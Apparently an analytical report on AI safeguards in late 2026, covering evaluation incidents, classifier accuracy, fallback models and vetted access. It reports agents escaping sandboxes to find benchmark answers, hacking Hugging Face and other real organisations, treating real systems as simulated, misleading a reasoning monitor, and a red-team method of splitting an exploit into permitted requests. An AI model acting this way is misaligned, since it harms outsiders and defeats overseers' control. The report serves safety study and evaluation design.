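AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers, but this time it simulated everything the model could reach. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

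Completing an attack takes both skill and a tendency to try. If Sol attempted the attack as often as Astra but failed more, part of the gap would reflect Astra's greater ability. Astra's higher completion rate matters to someone running it without safeguards, whatever the cause.

A simulation protects outsiders, but a model may act differently when it sees signs that its surroundings are fake. Anthropic ran into this problem with simulations based on the summer's incidents. In one set of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time. In each of those harmful runs, it correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its written reasoning. The automated system running the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

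OpenAI's own tests ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order to AISI's. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in browsing and office tasks. A low rate on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another. All of these results compare one model with another, and none isolates the effect of the classifiers.

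### The safeguards missing in the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The agents got out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and looked online for the benchmark's answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model was responsible for most of the attack.

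In its August technical report, OpenAI lists three kinds of safeguard that it uses in its products but had left out of these tests:

- the cyber safeguards, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests
- the system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell a model, among other things, to stay within its task
- auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen

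OpenAI had also said in July that it intentionally left off newer safeguards for long tasks, and that the models had "reduced cyber refusals". It does not explain in either document how it reduced the refusals. In the technical report, OpenAI notes that models in research tests often lack the safety training it gives its released models, but it does not say whether these two models lacked it. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how much of the attack was due to missing classifiers and how much to weaker training.

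Some protections were in place but failed. The sandbox restricted network access, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's security monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the June decision.

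The benchmark also contributed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also used the board more.

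### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

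Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the missing safeguards more clearly than OpenAI's reports do. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses against misuse, but unlike helpful-only models, they kept their safety training. Their trained refusals did not prevent the breaches, although the models had instructions to carry out a hacking exercise and the false statement about internet access made the situation harder to judge.

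The three models reasoned about their targets differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation and published malicious software, which ran on 15 outside systems. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it usually continued the attack.

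Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later judged the models more critically, concluding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the runs and letting the models carry on. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when it was unambiguous.

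Opus 4.7 responded more to signs about permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of the unedited reruns and 67% of those with such evidence added. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. Anthropic discovered the incident in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

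### Harmful users and models that exceed their instructions

Developers designed their subject classifiers to stop harmful users, such as someone who wants to break into a company. A model that breaks into a company unasked can cause the same damage, but it is a different problem. Whether a model has exceeded its instructions depends on what the user asked for and which systems the user had permission to use.

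The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons also did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. This gap concerned only the risk from users. A contractor seeking help with a weapon would have faced one less barrier, whereas in the July incidents nobody running the tests wanted to harm the organisations that the models attacked.

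A subject classifier can still stop a model from exceeding its instructions, but how well it does so depends on the task.

| | The task involves hacking | The task looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The user wants to cause harm** | The classifier can block the request | The user may have disguised the request well enough to get past |
| **The model exceeds its instructions** | The classifier may block the task before the model does anything wrong | The classifier has little to flag until the model's own actions resemble an attack |

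Anthropic's simulations provide some evidence about models that exceed their instructions during ordinary work, which the July incidents do not, because they all began with hacking tasks. Anthropic gave models software and data tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox's boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, in none.

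This result also matters for Fable 5, because an ordinary data task contains nothing that should make its classifiers switch to a weaker model at the start. The classifiers might flag the model's actions once it begins testing the boundary, but Anthropic reported no results for these tasks with the cyber classifiers on.

### The missing comparison

Measuring what the classifiers contribute would require running the same tasks with them on and off. None of the reports on these incidents describes a live test of this kind. Anthropic came closest by running its cyber classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the records of its first three incidents.

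All three sets of classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions. Anthropic thinks this happened because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The result supports its claim that its public safeguards would have prevented the breaches, but they would have done so by stopping the exercise before the model did anything unauthorized. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, each set flagged more than 40% of turns. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, so the classifiers were also flagging hacking that the exercise allowed.

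Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 20 of 100 hacking exercises. One classifier stops all 100 exercises at the first message. Another stops 18 of the 20 bad runs and only 2 of the other 80. The first prevents every unsanctioned attack, but a company that uses the model for authorised hacking needs the second, because only the second can distinguish a model that is following its instructions from one that is not.

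Anthropic also tested a classifier closer to the second kind. The auto mode in Claude Code checks each action the model proposes and blocks those that could be harmful or that the user might not want.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block in limited reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action, which auto mode blocked again |
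| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic judged that auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents. It might have missed most of the research model's actions because they looked like an ordinary exercise, which it was instructed not to block. Even a classifier that checks individual actions can therefore miss an unauthorised attack that looks like an authorised one.

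OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark with and without some safeguards. These were the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, rather than classifiers. With them, the model attacked systems outside its task at less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. OpenAI called these experiments preliminary, and it changed the prompt and the harness together, so the effect could come from either.

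If that result holds, clear standing instructions may do a lot to keep a model within its task, even with the classifiers off. OpenAI also said that its production classifiers would have flagged the dangerous ExploitGym answers, but gave no rate. As in Anthropic's replay, blocking those answers would have kept the benchmark from measuring what OpenAI wanted to know.

The July incidents and the Astra test show that a model can be dangerous with its safeguards switched off, but they do not measure how much the classifiers reduce that danger. A better test would use harmless-looking tasks, make some of them impossible, and run each one many times with the classifiers on and many times with them off. The testers would count the unsanctioned actions, as well as the legitimate runs that the classifiers interrupted.

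### Changes to testing

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then built a classifier that flags attempts to escape a test and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. This lets testers measure hacking skill without leaving the model free to attack outsiders. Anthropic later wrote that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the July incidents, but gave no detection rate.

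Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, they should seal the test off from the internet and verify the seal before each evaluation. They should let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and confirm that the challenge has a solution. They should also monitor each run in real time and stop any run that goes beyond the test's limits.

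Prompts should now give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. If that claim is false, as it was in July, the model may treat the real internet as part of the simulation. An instruction still applies even when the network is misconfigured. In the reruns with Opus 4.7, a direct instruction stopped every attack, which is some evidence for this approach.

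AISI will no longer provide internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task as intended, and it is searching past tests for similar behaviour. OpenAI is putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

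Anthropic's results are a reason to be cautious about monitors that read a model's reasoning. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the July incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic gave it only the actions. The reasoning did help in the research model's incident, which the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not described the harm it had caused.

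Sealing off a test also makes it less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. A tester can accept this, but a security team that uses Mythos 5 to protect a working network has to let the model reach real systems. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing rules for partners that use the model this way.

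## Narrower blocks and verified access, August to December 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology questions and a wide range of cybersecurity requests. It narrowed these blocks in three updates between August and November, and opened programmes that let vetted professionals use the model with some blocks removed. It published much more about how many harmless requests the updates stopped blocking than about how many dangerous ones they might let through.

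### The August biology update

Anthropic rewrote the rules in the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research, and announced the update on 7 August. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

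Fable 5 should now usually answer someone who asks what a blood test result means. A virologist gains much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model. Research requests are harder to sort because someone planning to hurt people might ask for the same help as a scientist. In Anthropic's two examples, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

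An 85% drop in fallbacks could come from a more accurate classifier or from a higher threshold for blocking, which would let more dangerous requests through. In this invented example, 1,000,000 biology requests include 100 dangerous ones, and both changes cut fallbacks by 85%.

| Classifier | Harmless requests that fall back | Dangerous requests missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 200,000 | 1 |
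| After the update, version A | 30,000 | 1 |
| After the update, version B | 30,000 | 20 |

Suppose each harmless user gains 1 unit when Fable 5 answers instead of the fallback model, and each missed dangerous request does 10,000 units of harm. Version A is then worth 170,000 units more than the old classifier. Version B spares as many harmless users as Version A but misses 19 more dangerous requests, so it is worth 20,000 units less than the old classifier.

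The false negative rate therefore determines whether an update like this is an improvement, and Anthropic's announcement did not include it. Anthropic also did not say what share of harmless biology questions still went to the fallback model, or how well the new classifier resisted attempts to bypass it. Users complain about wrongful blocks, but someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it. A developer that adjusts a classifier in response to complaints will tend to loosen it too far unless the developer also keeps testing the classifier with its own attacks.

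In September, Anthropic described the 85% differently, saying that the classifier triggered 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That description leaves out the research requests that Anthropic still blocks on purpose. If research had made up a fifth of the original fallbacks and none of it was unblocked, an 85% drop in the rest would have reduced the total by only 68%. Both statements can be true if research was a small part of the original fallbacks.

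### Fable 5.1: a better classifier and a looser rule

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with new cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the improvement both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These are different measures because an intervention can be a correct block.

Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, work that Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to develop exploits, run penetration tests or search for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic blocks work on binaries because people without the source code are more often attackers.

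Suppose that of 100 interventions by the old safeguards, 50 were on searches for flaws in source code, 30 on ordinary programming and 20 on exploits. Allowing the searches removes 50 interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate. If retraining also removes 10 of the 30 mistakes on ordinary programming, the total falls by 60%, but only a sixth of that fall comes from better accuracy. Anthropic did not publish the real split, but it reported that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive coding than Fable 5, so the classifier probably became more accurate too.

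The two changes need different evidence. A more accurate classifier is an improvement if it misses no more dangerous requests than before. A looser rule allows requests that the developer used to block deliberately, so it is safe only if those requests are not very dangerous.

The test results mostly support the looser rule for Fable 5.1. In the OSS-Fuzz test of finding unknown flaws, Mythos 5.1 caused a memory crash in 78.7% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. Opus 5 was already public and allowed to look for flaws in source code, so letting Fable 5.1 do the same gave attackers little they did not already have, at least as far as crashes measure the value of a flaw.

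That reasoning may not hold for the next version, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Finding a flaw that other available models cannot find is high-risk work under the categories Anthropic published after the June recall. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that, on its other tests, Mythos 5.2 is only about as good at finding flaws as Claude Opus 5.5.

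In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. If the successive reductions compound, cybersecurity blocks would be at 16% of their level before September and biology blocks at 9% of their level before August. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and different kinds of request. Anthropic said the new safeguards were as robust as the old ones.

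### What still gets through

Anthropic published more about missed requests in cybersecurity than in biology. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test made of harmful cyber examples, meaning they flag essentially all of them. The examples are fixed, so the test does not cover adaptive attacks. For a separate test on vulnerability searches, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had picked up, so the test would miss any kind of request that the probes miss.

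Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for published flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible bypasses. In 10 of them, the testers divided the task into requests that the rules allow, such as repairing a flaw and writing a test to check the repair, or explaining a type of flaw. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal.

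Four of those 10 sessions ended with a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 wrote. The fourth used the old Log4Shell flaw. In that session, Fable 5.1 wrote several components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

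Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, the method adds little uplift, but Anthropic did not present this as a test result. The obvious test would be to give the weaker model the same four tasks and the same amount of human help, without any of Fable 5.1's material.

A more accurate classifier might not stop this method, since each request was allowed. Allowing more defensive work also gives an attacker more material to collect. The developer has to notice that several conversations belong to one project, which is difficult when another company's model does the last step.

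Other testers got less. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones, and 10a Labs got nothing usable as a weapon from more than 6,700 prompts. Anthropic's own automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The looser rule therefore did not make the remaining cyber blocks noticeably easier to defeat in these tests.

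### A different fallback for each subject

At launch, Fable 5 sent all blocked requests in its apps to Claude Opus 4.8. After releasing Opus 5, Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 for blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity and switched to Opus 5 for those about biology and chemistry, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. That page does not explain why the fallback model differs by topic, but the cyber scores suggest a reason.

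| Model, without cyber safeguards | Working Firefox exploits | OSS-Fuzz targets fully taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 0 |

On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 succeeds 9% as often as Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5 succeeds 53% as often. Sending a blocked exploit request to Opus 5 would therefore give an attacker a good chance of success unless Opus 5's own classifiers blocked the request.

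Those classifiers would have to stop about 83% of such requests just to bring the attacker's success rate down to that of an Opus 4.8 with no safeguards. They may well do so, but a developer that falls back to Opus 5 has to show that this second set of classifiers works, whereas one that falls back to Opus 4.8 can argue that the model usually can't finish the exploit. A disguise that gets past the first set of classifiers may also get past the second.

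Stacking classifiers also makes fallback less useful to honest users. Requests reach the fallback model because one classifier has already flagged them, so a similar classifier on the second model will probably block many of them. The user then has to reword the request or give up, which fallback was meant to avoid.

Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and cannot help a malicious user as much, but it gives no figure for the gap. A comparison of two newer models suggests that the gap can be modest. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which graders estimated how long people would need to reproduce model-assisted plans without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for plans made with Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5.

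Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in late September, shows how quickly a fallback model can catch up with the model it stands in for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Opus 5.5's scores without safeguards next to those of the restricted models.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, cybersecurity | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery, finding published flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
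| Design of proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic's next general-purpose model, Opus 5.5, beat it on all three tests. If Fable 5.1 had then fallen back to Opus 5.5 without further classifiers, it would have given an attacker a stronger model. Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

Keeping an old fallback model limits what attackers get, but it also hurts legitimate users who are wrongly blocked. When Fable 5.2 blocks a penetration tester's request, the tester gets an answer from a model older than Fable 5. With each release, the fallback falls further behind the main model, and its answers become less of an improvement over a refusal for these users.

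For one subject, AI development, Anthropic tried limiting the underlying model instead. While training Fable 5.2, it held back gains in some skills that could speed up that work, such as improving the design of language models. It says the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that ordinary programming did not suffer. If this works, the limit, unlike a classifier, still applies after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights. But it also applies to every user, so a developer can't lift it for a trusted one by changing the configuration.

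### Who gets verified access

The programmes for vetted users give honest professionals an alternative to the fallback model. Anthropic had two such programmes by the autumn, and also sold a security product that used Mythos without giving customers direct access to it.

| Route | Who can use it | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Approved security teams | Fewer cyber blocks on Opus and Sonnet models, and later Mythos | Monitoring, and by default 30 days of stored traffic on Mythos |
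| Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved life scientists | Biology safeguards suited to professional research | All other safeguards |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos scans their code | Customers cannot prompt Mythos themselves |

Anthropic opened these routes gradually. In August, the cyber programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic had enrolled the first life scientists in a programme it developed with the US government. It could offer the model only to a set of US organisations. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through either programme, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

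In 2025, when Anthropic first exempted some users from its classifiers, it checked whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected their information. The last check matters because an approved customer with poor security could let an attacker in without knowing it.

Claude Security restricts the output instead of the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can steer the model directly. A customer of Claude Security chooses code to scan and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit. A list of unrepaired flaws would still help an attacker who scanned someone else's program, so the product is safest when customers scan only code they are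 responsible for.

With direct access, much of the risk depends on account security rather than the classifiers, because a stolen login comes with the blocks already lifted. This risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each approved organisation has 50 people with access, and each year an attacker steals and misuses one login in 10,000. With 200 organisations, about the number in Project Glasswing in June, that averages one misused login a year, and with 2,000 it averages ten. Larger programmes help more defenders, but they need better account security to keep the total risk constant.

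Some approved users write exploits as part of their jobs, so a monitor would need other signs that an account had been stolen, such as a hospital security team's account suddenly being used to attack a bank. Anthropic says its safeguards look for patterns across many requests, but it has not published how often they would catch a stolen account.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Business customers had raised concerns about Anthropic's 30-day storage of traffic on these models. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* points out that paying users of earlier Claude models could opt out of storage, and that regulated industries require that option.

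Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raised the concern that safety monitoring is now close to possible government visibility. It noted that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order that set up a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government before release. The order concerns models, though, so the matching period is not evidence that officials can read customers' conversations.

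Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers. Under EFS, a customer keeps its prompts and the model's answers in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on that data, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. In November, EFS was in a private test with customers including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe.

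An employer may be better than Anthropic at judging whether an employee's request is suspicious, because it knows what the employee is supposed to be doing. But the employer is a poor reviewer if the company itself is misusing the model, or if an intruder controls the systems where it keeps the data. EFS could also make it harder to connect an attacker's requests across several companies, depending on what the monitoring reports to Anthropic. Anthropic called the system "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use" without giving detection rates.

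Until EFS is ready, only eligible enterprise customers can use Fable 5.2 with no stored data. Anthropic cannot search these customers' past traffic for a newly discovered jailbreak. They are less likely than anonymous users to be attackers, but attackers still have reason to steal their logins.

### How other developers release their strongest models

OpenAI also separates public access from vetted access. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted use of its cyber models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September on similar terms. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through Daybreak, a programme that continues the approach of its earlier Trusted Access for Cyber.

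By November, OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber. A headline linked from BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes it as able to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic lists it at 61% on CyScenarioBench, but warns that the companies' scores come from different tasks, so this score does not show that GPT-6 Cyber is weaker than Mythos 5.2.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it. This was closer to how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview in April than to how it handled Fable 5.

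| Model | Public access | Wider capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes, as Fable, with fallback for blocked cyber and biology requests | Mythos, through two verification programmes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, with refusals for advanced cyber requests | Vetted users, with plans to expand through Daybreak |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted at its announcement | Same restricted group at first |

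### Open-weight models and the time they leave

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without outside safeguards. Nobody can withdraw the model once people have copied it. Safeguards on other models therefore can't prevent people from getting uplift that an open-weight model already provides.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, open-weight models would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027. The delay could be longer for writing exploits than for reproducing crashes, just as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was wider for exploits.

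On one reading, the safeguards give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have similar models. Anthropic described its restricted release of Mythos Preview this way, as giving defenders "a window of time". The benefit depends on defenders using that time, and Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. A company that takes two months to find and repair a flaw benefits from a four-month lead, but one that takes a year may still be exposed when the lead ends.

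The other reading is that the safeguards mainly burden legitimate users. SecurityBrief UK reports that industry observers think attackers already use comparable tools in private, though it does not name the tools. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He thinks defenders can keep pace with attackers only when everyone can check their own code.

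The second reading is more convincing for simple work. When Anthropic reran the tasks behind the June recall, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, so blocking that work stopped honest programmers but did little to stop attackers. Letting Fable 5.1 search source code removed much of that burden, and Claude Security gives more companies the help that Boehm wanted.

The first reading is stronger for complete exploits, because an attacker limited to Opus 4.8 will rarely finish one. How long that obstacle lasts depends on when an open-weight model reaches the same level at exploit writing, which can't be determined from an average lag across cyber tasks.

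A delay helps defenders less in biology than in software, where a company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its customers within days. A new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer. A delay of a few months could still matter if governments used it to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, because someone with an open-weight model would still have to get past those checks.
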